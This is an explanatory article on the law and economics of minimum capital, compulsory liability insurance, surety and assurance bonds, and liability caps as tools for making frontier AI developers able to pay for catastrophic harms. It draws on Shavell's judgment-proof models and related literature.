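# Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers

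## Why a developer's limited means weaken liability, and the tools proposed

Minimum capital rules, bonds and compulsory insurance require a firm to show, before it starts a dangerous activity, that it can pay for the harm it might do to others. Such rules are called financial responsibility requirements. Drivers in nearly every US state must meet one, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, lists hazardous-waste transport, construction and banking among the businesses that often face them. Several researchers now propose extending these requirements to frontier AI developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The matter has become pressing in the United States. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump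 administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up future conflicts over who pays.

Tort law lets accident victims sue the party that wrongfully caused the accident for the cost of the harm. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to spend on precautions until another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. Economists distinguish a firm's care level, which is how carefully it acts, from its activity level, which is how much of the risky activity it undertakes. For a driver, these are how cautiously they drive each mile and how many miles they drive (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Liability matters most where the victims have no dealings with the business, because customers can punish an unsafe product by leaving. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) observes in *Don't Let AI Developers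 Hire Their Own Referees* that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it, such as a company that suffers a cyberattack by someone else's rogue model.

All of this assumes that the firm can pay. Creditors can take a company's assets but ordinarily not its shareholders' other property, so the owners lose nothing more once a judgment exceeds those assets. A company that could not pay in full the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of only $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility has too little reason to run the plant safely, and it may build the plant even if it should not be built.

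### A worked example

Take a developer with $100 billion that claimants can reach, and a 1% chance each year that one of its models causes a loss of $1 trillion. (For scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.) Expected harm, the loss multiplied by its probability, comes to $10 billion a year. Expected liability is the probability multiplied by the loss or the reachable assets, whichever is smaller:

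1% × min($1 trillion, $100 billion) = $1 billion a year

The victims, or whoever helps them, bear the remaining $9 billion. To see how this affects spending on safety, suppose the developer can buy three safety measures, one after another. The figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected harm avoided per year | Expected liability avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger containment of models under test | $0.2 billion | Chance of the loss falls from 1% to 0.6% | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
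| Closer monitoring of deployed models | $1 billion | Chance falls from 0.6% to 0.3% | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| A reliable way to shut down every copy quickly | $0.5 billion | Loss falls from $1 trillion to $400 billion | $1.8 billion | Nothing |

Each measure would benefit the public by more than it costs. A developer that considers only its own expected payments would buy the containment and nothing else, leaving expected harm at $6 billion a year when another $1.5 billion of spending would cut it to $1.2 billion. The shutdown measure would reduce the harm from an accident from $1 trillion to $400 billion, but it would save the developer nothing because either loss would bankrupt it. Weil had already argued in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, further harm doesn't affect its financial interests.

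Limited means also lead the developer to take on too many projects. With containment alone, its yearly cost is $0.8 billion ($0.2 billion for the measure and $0.6 billion in expected liability), so it will go ahead with any project that earns more than that. The true cost, including harm to others, is $2.9 billion a year even with all three measures in place. A project that earns $2 billion a year and benefits nobody else is therefore profitable for the developer but a loss for society, however carefully the developer runs it.

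The size of the gap depends partly on the liability rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under the negligence rule, a firm that took due care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that a firm may then take due care even if its assets are well below the possible loss. Suppose due care means taking all three measures, at $1.7 billion. Skimping would still be less expensive for a developer with $100 billion in assets, at $0.8 billion, but not for one with $300 billion, whose least expensive careless option would cost $2 billion. This advantage of the negligence rule depends on how well courts can say what due care is, which is doubtful for AI. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds little consensus on how to make these systems safe beyond broad ideas such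 as audits and testing.

Besides damages, executives may fear prosecution, new regulation or disgrace, any of which could raise safety spending above the table's predictions. Friedman thinks competition has the opposite effect, because a developer that shifts money and computing power to safety risks falling behind rivals that do not.

### Deterrence and compensation

A financial responsibility requirement can give a firm a reason to prevent an accident (deterrence) and provide money for the victims afterwards (compensation). It can easily do one without the other. Suppose the law made the developer add $300 billion of insurance to its own $100 billion. (The figure is only illustrative, since Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion.) Victims of the trillion-dollar loss would then collect $400 billion instead of $100 billion, however the insurer had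 priced the policy.

Whether insurance improves safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Monitoring costs the developer $1 billion. If the premium reflects the developer's risk, monitoring saves it $0.9 billion in premiums and $0.3 billion in its own expected liability, so the developer buys it. If the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, monitoring saves only the $0.3 billion, as it did without insurance, and the developer doesn't buy it.

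A policy can also deter accidents without compensating victims. Prison sentences, direct safety rules, and rules that keep poorly financed firms out of the industry can all do this. Shavell suggests that where compulsory liability insurance would make firms less careful, the best way to ensure compensation might be to require potential victims to buy their own insurance.

Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that a developer takes less care because someone else will bear the cost of harm. An uninsured developer would pay for a $50 billion accident out of its own funds. With $300 billion of cover, it might pay nothing, so it would have less reason to prevent the accident. Insurers can limit this problem through measures such as deductibles, inspections, risk-based prices and refusal to cover reckless developers. Friedman points out that judgment-proofness is itself a form of moral hazard,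 with the public bearing the cost. Unlike an insurer, the public does not charge the developer a premium or carry out inspections.

### The tools

The simplest tool is a minimum asset requirement, which a firm can meet only with its own assets, so the money at stake is the shareholders'. A regulator checks the accounts, but no outsider gains a new reason to check the safety work. If the law required the developer in the example to hold $400 billion, its owners would have to put in another $300 billion. Monitoring would then save $1.2 billion a year in expected liability, so the owners would want it. If they could not raise the money, the developer would have to stop.

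Assets that exist on the day of the check may be gone, or worth little, by the time people make claims. Trout notes that AI start-ups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms and brands, which are hard to turn into cash in a bankruptcy. Reserved capital addresses this by requiring the firm to keep some of its own money available for claims and not otherwise spend it or pay it out. Shareholders still stand to lose this money and the regulator still monitors compliance, but it has to verify a fund rather than value a whole company.

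Under a surety bond, a third party promises to pay if the firm fails in its duty, and has a right to recover the money from the firm. The surety pays first but the firm is ultimately liable, so the surety mainly has reason to monitor whether the firm will be able to repay. A firm may also post a bond in cash, which is much like reserved capital held by someone else.

Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold cover for harm done to others. The insurer's own capital is at stake, and it normally can't reclaim a covered loss from the firm, so it has good reason to study how the firm behaves, both when it sets the premium and while the policy runs. The firm pays for a distant disaster in yearly instalments, which it would rarely choose to do unprompted. At a price equal to the expected payout, $1 trillion of cover would cost the developer in the example $10 billion a year, and $9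 billion of that would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear. Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that owes nothing for harm has nothing to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point against the draft.

A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors forfeit their money to pay for losses if a defined disaster occurs. They hand over the money at the start, so victims do not depend on anyone's solvency later. Investors study the risk when deciding what return to demand, but they have few means of supervising the firm after they buy.

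### Liability caps and channelling

Lawmakers who fear that unlimited damages would destroy a useful industry have often set a liability cap, a legal limit on the damages a firm can owe. They may combine it with channelling, which places all legal liability for an accident on one party. If liability for an AI accident were channelled to the developer, victims could not also claim against the chip maker, the cloud host or the business that used the model. Insurers can then commit more of their capital to the one party that needs cover, but the others have less reason to be careful.

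A cap alone makes the deterrence gap worse. In the example, a $50 billion cap would halve the developer's expected liability to $0.5 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless argues for a cap on the model of nuclear power, together with channelling, strict liability and compulsory insurance. He reasons that insolvency already acts as a cap, so it would be an improvement to set the legal limit well above what a developer could pay and require insurance to match. With a $200 billion cap and full insurance priced according to risk, the developer would bear an expected cost of $2 billion a year, twice what it bears under nominally unlimited liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would produce more care and expects it would mostly reduce activity. He gives no data for this, and it need not hold, because the shutdown measure in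 the table begins to save the developer money only when more than $400 billion is at stake, so a cap above that amount could still produce more care.

Weil wants the insurance without a cap on liability. Developers would remain fully liable and insure against part of that liability. If the premium forced a developer to slow down or change direction, he would see that as the intended result.

### Advocates and critics

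Weil and Trout are the main advocates of compulsory insurance for frontier AI, and Friedman would also require all the other developers to pay when one of them cannot. Schwarcz and Wolff are the main critics. They argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers lack the data to price AI risk, cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and may help clients limit their liability without making anything safer. If they are right, the uniform premium in the example is the realistic case, and compulsory cover would pay victims but do little for safety. Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has since raised a doubt about the premise that limited means weaken liability. He concluded that a liability of $20 billion, roughly what insurers could cover, could bankrupt many AI start-ups but almost certainly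 not the largest technology companies. If those companies are careless, he reasoned, there must be other causes, such as the race for market share. The developer in the example could also pay $20 billion in full, so it has no deterrence gap for a loss of that size.

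## Economic models: minimum assets compared with compulsory insurance

Minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance both leave more money for victims, but they change a firm's behaviour in different ways. Shavell's 2005 article compares the two in a formal model, and he knew of no earlier work that had done so. Other economists have used different assumptions, some of which suit a frontier AI developer better.

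### Too little care, too much activity

The model concerns injurers, meaning people or firms whose activity might harm others. Five quantities describe each of them:

- g, the injurer's gain from the activity
- x, the cost of the care it takes
- p(x), the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, though each further unit of care reduces it by less
- h, the harm that an accident does
- y, the injurer's assets

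In the model, injurers are strictly liable and risk-neutral, meaning they consider only average outcomes. The regulator can check an injurer's assets but not its gain from the activity or how much care it takes. Shavell also assumes that gains and assets are unrelated, so a poor injurer is as likely as a rich one to have a valuable project.

The activity costs society x + p(x)h, which is the care plus the expected harm. Another dollar of care reduces expected harm by −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the slope of the probability. The total is therefore lowest when

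1 = −p′(x)h

Call this level of care X. The activity is worth having if the gain is at least X + p(X)h.

An injurer can't lose more than it owns, so it minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

If an injurer's assets y are less than the harm h, it stops adding care when 1 = −p′(x)y, even though another dollar of care would still prevent about h/y dollars of expected harm. An injurer whose assets are a tenth of the harm will thus turn down precautions that prevent nine dollars of expected harm for every dollar spent. It also enters the activity whenever its gain exceeds x + p(x)y, although the true cost is x + p(x)h.

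For example, suppose the harm is 100 (in millions or billions of dollars) and the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.25/x, where x is spending on care. This formula is chosen only because it gives round answers. The best level of care is 5, which leaves a 5% chance of an accident and a total cost of 10. An injurer with assets of 25 spends only 2.5 on care and runs a 10% chance of an accident. It expects to pay 5 altogether, half of it in damages, so it will take up an activity that earns 6 even though the activity's true cost is 12.5.

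### What a minimum asset requirement changes

An asset requirement bars every injurer whose assets fall below a stated amount. Shavell at first treats assets as fixed, so the rule can only determine who may enter. It does not change how much care the admitted injurers take. For example, the injurer with assets of 25 spends 2.5 on care whether the requirement is 25 or zero.

Suppose the requirement rises just enough to exclude injurers with assets of 25. Those with gains below 5 would have stayed out anyway. Those with gains between 5 and 12.5 would have entered and done more harm than good, so excluding them is a benefit. Those with gains above 12.5 would have done more good than harm, even with the poor care they take, but the regulator has to exclude them too because it can't observe gains.

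Some requirement is desirable if and only if the average gain is less than p(0)h, the expected harm when an injurer takes no care. This is because the poorest injurers have nothing to lose, so they take no care and enter however small their gain. Admitting them adds the average gain but also adds expected harm of p(0)h. Nobody knows either figure for frontier AI. The model also includes only the injurer's own gain, whereas much of the benefit of a useful AI system could go to its users and to people who build on it. A regulator who ignored those benefits would set the requirement too high.

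The best requirement is always below the full harm. In the example, an injurer with assets of 99 spends 4.97 on care, very close to the ideal 5. It enters wrongly only if its gain is between 9.95 and 10, and society then loses at most 0.05. A requirement of 100 would exclude this injurer even if its gain were 20, and society would lose a net benefit of 10. Lowering the requirement slightly below 100 therefore admits some valuable projects and almost no harmful ones.

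Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, works out the cost of excluding poorly funded firms from a competitive industry. A firm produces if the market price covers its production cost, its care and its expected liability. Victims bear part of the accident costs of poorly funded firms, which gives those firms an artificial advantage and leads the industry to produce too much at too low a price. An asset requirement removes these firms and raises the price, so some richer firms with higher production costs start producing. A wealthy firm may thus replace a poorer one that had lower production costs. In AI, for example, a start-up with a cheaper way of training models could be displaced by an established company. Shavell assumes that firms are too small to influence the price, so his model leaves out the market power that a few surviving developers might gain.

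### Insurance when the insurer can see care

Most of the statutes that Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets towards an insurance requirement, and he models a rule of that kind. Let z be the required amount, c the insurance cover and π the premium. The firm may operate if

y − π + c ≥ z

Insurers compete and have no running costs, so the premium equals the expected payout, p(x)c.

Firms have to be compelled to buy insurance because part of the premium pays for losses they would never otherwise bear, as with the developer's $1 trillion of cover. A risk-averse firm may insure anyway, but in Shavell's 1986 model even a risk-averse firm buys no insurance if its assets are below a critical level.

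When the law does compel it, a firm with assets below z buys the least cover that satisfies the rule. It pays the premium for certain and loses everything else it owns, y − π, if there is an accident. Since y − π equals z − c, its expected cost comes to

x + p(x)c + p(x)(z − c) = x + p(x)z

The firm therefore behaves as though it had assets of z. If z equals the full harm, it takes the best level of care and enters the market only when it should. In the numerical example, the firm with assets of 25 would buy cover of about 79 for a premium of about 4. It would raise its spending on care from 2.5 to 5, because the insurer would otherwise charge it more.

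Shavell proves that, when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. The proof compares rules that exclude the same injurers. In the example, full cover of 100 costs a careful firm 5, so an insurance requirement of 100 excludes everyone with assets below 5, as does an asset requirement of 5. A firm with assets of exactly 5 spends about 1.1 on care under the asset rule and has a 22% chance of an accident, but under the insurance rule it spends 5 on care, which lowers the chance to 5%.

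Requiring full cover isn't always the best rule. A firm with assets of 4 and a project worth 20 can't pay the premium, so the value of its project is lost. If enough firms are in this position, a low asset requirement does better than full compulsory cover, though a smaller insurance requirement does better still. Shavell's earlier articles and Jost's *Limited Liability and the Requirement to Purchase Insurance* (1996) had favoured full cover, which Shavell explains by saying that they left out injurers who can't afford the premium.

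### Insurance when the insurer can't see care

If the insurer can't see how careful a firm is, it has to set the premium according to the care it expects. The firm then saves nothing on its premium by being more careful. What it stands to lose in an accident is

min(y − π, h − c)

Insurance reduces the amount a firm stands to lose in one of two ways. Cover can reduce what the firm pays, as it did for the developer's $50 billion accident. If the firm would go bankrupt even with insurance, only the premium reduces what it has to lose. For example, if a firm with assets of $200,000 faces a liability of $1 million, cover of $500,000 doesn't save its assets, so the cover itself doesn't change its incentives. But if the premium is $30,000, the firm has only $170,000 left to lose and will take less care than it would with $200,000.

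The table shows both cases for the firm with assets of 25 in the numerical example.

| Rule | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Cost to the firm | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 2.5 | 10% | 5 | 12.5 |
| Insurance to bring the total to 100, care observed | 5 | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Insurance to bring the total to 100, care not observed | 1.8 | 14% | 15.7 | 15.7 |

With insurance, the firm bears the whole cost of its activity in both cases, so it no longer enters when it shouldn't. But if the insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes, the firm is more dangerous than it was without insurance, because the premium of about 12 has taken almost half of what it had to lose.

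An insurance requirement may therefore be better or worse than an asset requirement when care is hidden. Shavell gives one numerical example of each.

In the example that favours insurance, harm is 100 and its probability is 10% however much care injurers take, so moral hazard does not arise. Two thirds of injurers would gain 5 from the activity and one third would gain 15. Expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should enter. Without a requirement, anyone with assets below 50 would enter, even to gain only 5, because they would expect to pay less than 5 in damages. The best asset requirement is therefore 50, which keeps out everyone who would gain 5 but also those who would gain 15 and own less than 50. If injurers must instead buy insurance cover of 100, the premium is 10. Those who would gain 5 stay out, and those who would gain 15 can enter if they own at least 10 to pay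 the premium. Insurance does better because it admits the injurers with assets between 10 and 50 who would gain 15.

In the example that favours assets, half of injurers own 20 and half own 50. Within each group, half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. Harm is again 100. An injurer can spend 2.49 on care, which reduces the probability of harm from 15% to 10%, or spend nothing. The care is worth buying, since it prevents 5 of expected harm. With care, the activity costs 12.49, including expected harm, so it is just worthwhile for those who would gain 13.

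An asset requirement of 50 works well here. For an injurer who owns 50, care reduces expected damages by 5% of 50, or 2.50, which is just more than it costs. The total it expects to pay is 7.49, so it enters if it would gain 13 and stays out if it would gain 5. Averaged over all injurers, society gains 0.13. No insurance requirement can match this:

| Required assets plus cover | Injurers who own 20 | Injurers who own 50 | Average gain to society, at best |
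|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | All enter and take no care | Those who would gain 13 enter and take care | −2.87 |
| 20 to 50 | Those who would gain 13 enter and take no care | Those who would gain 13 enter and take care | −0.37 |
| 50 to 86.67 | Those who would gain 13 enter and take no care | Those who would gain 13 enter, but stop taking care once the premium exceeds 0.20 | −0.37 |
| Above 86.67 | Stay out | Would take no care, and stay out | 0 |

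The poorer injurers never take care, so an insurance requirement has to be high enough to keep them out. The requirement must be 86.67 to do this, because 15% of 86.67 is 13. But the richer injurers must then buy more than 36.67 of cover to meet it, and paying the premium leaves them with less than 46.34. Care would then save them at most 2.32, so they stop taking care.

This example proves that compulsory insurance can do worse than a minimum asset requirement, but it gives little indication of how often. Shavell set the cost of care at 2.49 and the saving from it at 2.50, so even a tiny premium is enough to stop the richer injurers from taking care. The problem doesn't depend on such a small difference, though. In the earlier numerical example, where care varies smoothly, the chance of an accident still rose from 10% to 14% when insurers couldn't observe care.

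Shavell points out in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) that insurers who can't judge care may still be able to measure activity, such as the miles a driver covers or the oil a tanker ships. For an AI developer, the measure might be the number of models it trains or the amount of work customers give them. A premium that rose with activity would restrain it, even if it didn't make the developer more careful. Shavell adds that an insurer can investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the insured was careless. This is less useful against a firm that can't pay for the harm, because the firm can lose only its remaining assets and the refusal mainly hurts the victims.

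If insurers can see too little of the care firms take, the law might do better to forbid liability insurance. Risk-averse firms sometimes buy cover voluntarily, and a ban would put all their assets back at stake. Polborn argued in a 1998 article that such a ban can't be desirable. Shavell replied that this depends on Polborn's assumption that an accident can do only one amount of harm. In that case, anyone who chooses to insure buys enough cover to pay the victim in full. If harm varies, a firm may insure against small losses and still be unable to pay for large ones. AI accidents could range from a faulty invoice to a catastrophe, so they fit Shavell's assumption better than Polborn's.

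### How well the assumptions fit a frontier developer

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers can't tell careful AI developers from careless ones. If they are right, the industry fits the hidden-care case. The model's other assumptions also affect which rule looks better.

Full compulsory cover wrongly excludes a firm only if it can't pay the premium. A firm may be able to borrow against its expected profits, whereas a driver can't borrow against the pleasure of driving. Shavell concludes that full cover is best if the firm can borrow and insurers can observe how much care it takes. A commercial developer that can raise money from investors fits this description. A developer that gives its models away is more like the driver, because most of the benefit goes to other people and lenders can't collect it.

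Shavell's basic model assumes that a firm's assets are fixed, which is a poor assumption for frontier developers. It leaves out the developer whose owners put in another $300 billion to meet a requirement. When firms can raise capital, a requirement excludes fewer worthwhile projects and gives those that comply more to lose, so the best requirement is higher. If raising capital cost nothing, the law could require assets equal to the full harm. Owners can also move assets out of claimants' reach. A large company might put its AI work in a subsidiary with little money of its own, in which case y is the subsidiary's assets, however rich the parent is. The law could make the parent liable as well, but that can also backfire. Shavell cites 1997 work by Boyd and Ingberman in which parties that are liable for someone else's accidents reduce their own capital to limit what they could lose.

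The case for either rule also depends on who is harmed. In Shavell's 2002 paper, asset requirements are undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers. Customers who know the risk and the firm's assets expect to bear p(x)(h − y) themselves, so they pay that much less for the product. The lower price makes the firm bear the full cost of its accidents, so it takes the best level of care. If customers can't see a firm's assets, the best-funded firms publish their accounts to earn a higher price. The next best-funded firms then have reason to do the same, and so on until all have disclosed. If customers can see assets but not risk, firms take too little care. Customers still buy only when the product is worth its full cost to them, so an asset requirement would only prevent worthwhile sales.

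Frontier AI can harm its customers as well as the outsiders Weil describes. Shavell's reasoning gives a clear case for a financial responsibility requirement only where outsiders are harmed. But he assumes that customers understand the risks on average, which may be optimistic for AI. Governments often impose such requirements even where customers are the usual victims, probably to make sure they are compensated. Shavell considers this an expensive way to compensate people, and cites a survey of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

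### Care that costs money

In Shavell's model care is a matter of effort, like paying attention at the wheel, and doesn't reduce the money available for damages. A developer's safety work costs money, mostly for staff and computing power. Van ‘t Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, call Shavell's treatment unrealistic for firms. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, assumes instead that the injurer pays for care out of its assets. If an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, its expected cost becomes

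x + p(x)(y − x)

When a firm pays for care out of its own assets, it leaves less money for victims to collect. Each dollar spent costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when it spends x on care, because it would lose that dollar in an accident anyway. This encourages spending on care, but the spending also leaves the firm with less to protect, which weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. Beard found that the injurer might take too little care or too much, and that a richer injurer doesn't necessarily take more. In *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, Friehe and Tabbach find that more assets may even raise the total cost to society.

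These results are a weaker objection to asset requirements, which exclude poor firms on the theory that they are the least careful, when accidents are rare. Shavell notes that the discount on care is then small. With a 1% chance of disaster, a dollar of care costs the developer 99 cents. Excessive care would be a more serious possibility if an accident were both likely and ruinous, but a developer that expected such an accident would have other reasons to stop.

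### Money from investors

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, models a firm that depends on a lender and finds that making the lender liable for the firm's accidents can make them more frequent. The lender charges more to cover its possible liability, which leaves the owner with less to lose in an accident, just as an insurance premium does. The lender may also require the owner to put in more capital, which has the opposite effect. Pitchford finds that partial lender liability works best, and that an equivalent minimum equity requirement is just as efficient.

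The equity requirement does well because it brings new money into the firm, whereas Shavell's asset requirement only keeps poor firms out. A developer that can call on its owners for more capital is closer to Pitchford's model. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford's (2001) reply to comments on the article, adds that the perverse effect is weaker when the lender has bargaining power or substantial wealth. Large investors in AI may have both.

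Banking offers a reason to combine capital and insurance. Economists who study bank capital rules often assume that the government insures deposits without charging risky banks more. Banks then profit from risky loans, and a capital requirement counters this by putting more of the owners' money at stake. The same reasoning would support making developers hold some capital beneath a compulsory insurance policy, particularly if the insurer charges careful and careless developers the same.

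### When care limits the size of the harm

Shavell's care makes accidents less likely but doesn't make them smaller. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reverse this. The probability p is fixed and the harm, h(x), falls as care rises. An injurer that expects to go bankrupt in any accident then gains nothing by making the accident smaller, so it takes no care at all. It takes the best level of care, X, only if staying solvent is cheaper than risking everything it owns:

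X + p·h(X) ≤ p·y

Dividing by p gives the assets the developer needs, h(X) + X/p. This amount is more than the harm that would remain if the developer took proper care.

The reliable shutdown measure in the table of safety measures is care of this kind. With a 0.3% chance of an accident, its yearly cost of $0.5 billion divided by 0.003 is about $167 billion, and adding the remaining loss of $400 billion gives about $567 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay for the smaller accident in full but still wouldn't buy the measure.

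This changes the best asset requirement. In Shavell's model, injurers with slightly too few assets to pay in full still take almost as much care as they should, so the law should let some of them operate. In Kim and Koh's model, such injurers take no care and cause the largest possible harm. If that harm is large enough relative to the gains from the activity, the best policy is to exclude every injurer below the threshold. The requirement may then exceed the harm a careful firm would cause.

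Safety work at AI companies includes both testing a model before release, which makes an accident less likely, and shutting it down quickly, which limits the damage. The more that safety depends on limiting damage, the stronger Kim and Koh's case for excluding developers that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. But their model ignores any benefit to the public beyond the developer's own gain, and a $567 billion requirement would admit only the richest companies.

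Kim and Koh find that letting injurers count insurance toward a minimum asset requirement improves outcomes whenever some restriction is worthwhile. The required amount should then be at least as high as under a rule that counts only assets, and usually higher. A firm can meet it by paying a premium, so a stricter rule excludes fewer firms and makes those that enter bear more of the cost. This result depends on a generous policy, in which the insurer pays a fixed sum after any accident and the insured keeps whatever the victims don't take. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured owes, so a developer with cover for most of the harm would have little reason to limit that harm unless the insurer rewarded it for doing so.

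### Limits on what the regulator and insurer can do

Both models assume that the regulator knows how harm depends on care and how gains and assets vary among injurers. Nobody has such figures for frontier AI, so the formulas can't be used to calculate a required amount in dollars. Shavell also assumes that the regulator can't observe care and therefore can't impose safety rules directly. If it can, such rules become an alternative, and he left the comparison to later research. The assumption of strict liability matters less, because a firm with too few assets to make due care worthwhile also has to pay for its accidents under the negligence rule, so the main conclusions hold under that rule too.

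The assumption that insurers will sell as much cover as the law demands is harder to accept. Trout estimates that one company can buy roughly $20 billion of cover. Under Shavell's rule, a firm with assets of at least z buys no insurance and behaves as it did before, so setting z at $20 billion would have no effect on a developer with $100 billion. The law could instead require $20 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own assets. Even if the insurer could observe everything the developer did and priced the cover accordingly, the developer would then act as though it had about $120 billion to lose, against a possible loss of $1 trillion.

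## How bonds, reserved capital and catastrophe bonds work

If commercial insurers can commit only about $20 billion to one company, the money for a larger accident must come from elsewhere. Bonds and reserved capital draw on the developer's own funds or on a promise the developer must later fulfill, while catastrophe bonds draw on investors' money. Each tool's effect on safety depends largely on who bears the loss after victims are paid.

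### Cash deposits, letters of credit and surety bonds

Suppose a law makes a developer post a $10 billion bond against harm to outsiders. The developer can deposit cash with the regulator or with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the money on agreed terms. Victims collect from the deposit after an accident, and otherwise the developer eventually gets it back. The developer can also deposit safe securities instead of cash. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, give the example of the Miller Act, a 1935 statute that makes contractors on federal construction work post bonds. A contractor may deposit US government bonds and authorise the government to collect on them if the contractor defaults.

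A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the regulator presents certain documents, such as a statement that the developer has not paid a court judgment. The bank pays quickly because it checks only the documents and does not assess the underlying dispute. It then collects the $10 billion from the developer. To make sure it can, the bank usually demands collateral or cuts back the developer's other borrowing beforehand.

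With a surety bond, a surety company cosigns the developer's obligation for a fee, which Costanza and Cornwell put at 1–5% of the bond. The surety owes money only if the developer has failed in its duty, so it can investigate and contest a claim before paying. If it pays, the developer has to reimburse it.

| Tool | Who pays the victims | Who bears the loss if the developer is solvent | Who bears it if the developer is bankrupt |
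|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | Escrow agent or regulator | Developer | Developer |
| Letter of credit | Bank | Developer | Bank, beyond its collateral |
| Surety bond | Surety | Developer | Surety, beyond its collateral |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

Gould's *Project security* classes suretyship and insurance together as special kinds of indemnity, but they have opposite effects on a solvent firm's incentive to take precautions. For example, a developer might face a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, which it could halve by spending $40 million a year. If it has full insurance and the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium stays the same and the developer saves nothing. Under a surety bond, the developer would have to repay the surety the $10 billion, so the precaution saves it $50 million a year in expected repayments. The developer would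 therefore pay for the precaution even if the surety knew nothing about AI safety.

A surety can recover from the developer only what the developer still owns. If the law required a developer with $100 billion to post a $300 billion bond, the surety could recover at most a third of a full payout. The rest would in effect be insurance, and the surety would either price it as insurance or refuse to issue the bond. Like lenders, sureties normally accept only firms that they expect to repay them. A surety bond therefore keeps the developer's existing wealth at stake but does not add to that wealth.

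Sureties are most comfortable bonding a duty with a clear end, such as finishing a building to an agreed design. They can be reluctant to bond even a building project at full value before the detailed design is complete. A developer's duty to prevent a new AI model from seriously harming third parties would be much harder for them to assess.

### Assurance bonds: deposit the worst case, then earn it back

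A deposit can also give a firm a reason to find out how dangerous its product is. In *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, Perrings (1989) argues that when an activity has no historical precedent, firms have little private incentive to uncover a possible disaster like that of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that a firm, besides paying for known damage, should deposit the current best estimate of the largest damage its activity might do. The deposit would go into an interest-bearing escrow account. The firm would recover it, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the suspected damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage did occur, the account would pay for repairs and compensate the injured.

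Costanza and Cornwell proposed assurance bonds for cases of true uncertainty, where nobody knows the probability of harm. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many, but they can't do this for a newly synthesised chemical. Under ordinary rules the public bears the cost of this uncertainty. An assurance bond shifts that cost to the firm, which can recover its money in stages as the evidence improves. A quasi-judicial body would settle disputes over refunds using independent science, with the burden of proof on the firm.

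Suppose a developer has to deposit $20 billion before it releases a model. The account earns 4%, but the money would earn 12% in the business, so the deposit costs the developer $1.6 billion a year. Research costing $500 million could show that the worst case is really $5 billion. The developer would then get $15 billion back, which would save it $1.2 billion a year, and the research would pay for itself in five months. Liability alone gives a much weaker reason to do this research, because a developer that expects to escape or outlast any lawsuit gains little from knowing the danger. Costanza and Cornwell add that a bond makes the firm feel the cost of risk while it is making its decisions.

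They also claim that the bond would cost firms little on average, since the money keeps earning interest. But an assurance bond is supposed to encourage developers to pay for research as well as to avoid accidents. If the deposit earned almost as much as the business did, a developer would gain little from an early refund and would have less reason to pay for research, although it would still want to avoid losing the deposit in an accident.

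Costanza and Cornwell answer the objection that only large companies could afford the deposit by arguing that businesses that can't bear the financial responsibility shouldn't pass the danger to the public. They suggest that small firms could form associations to share the burden or, preferably, move to safer activities. In AI, moving to safer activities might mean building applications on models for which another company has already posted a bond.

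Setting the amount is harder. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities Involving Uncertain Future Effects* that an activity with no precedents provides no observations from which to work out the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. A developer could argue for a worst case of $1 billion and a critic for $1 trillion, and neither could point to past accidents as evidence. Requiring a bond of $1 trillion would effectively ban almost every developer. But a bond can also be too small to work. Costanza and Cornwell mention mine bonds so low that companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the land.

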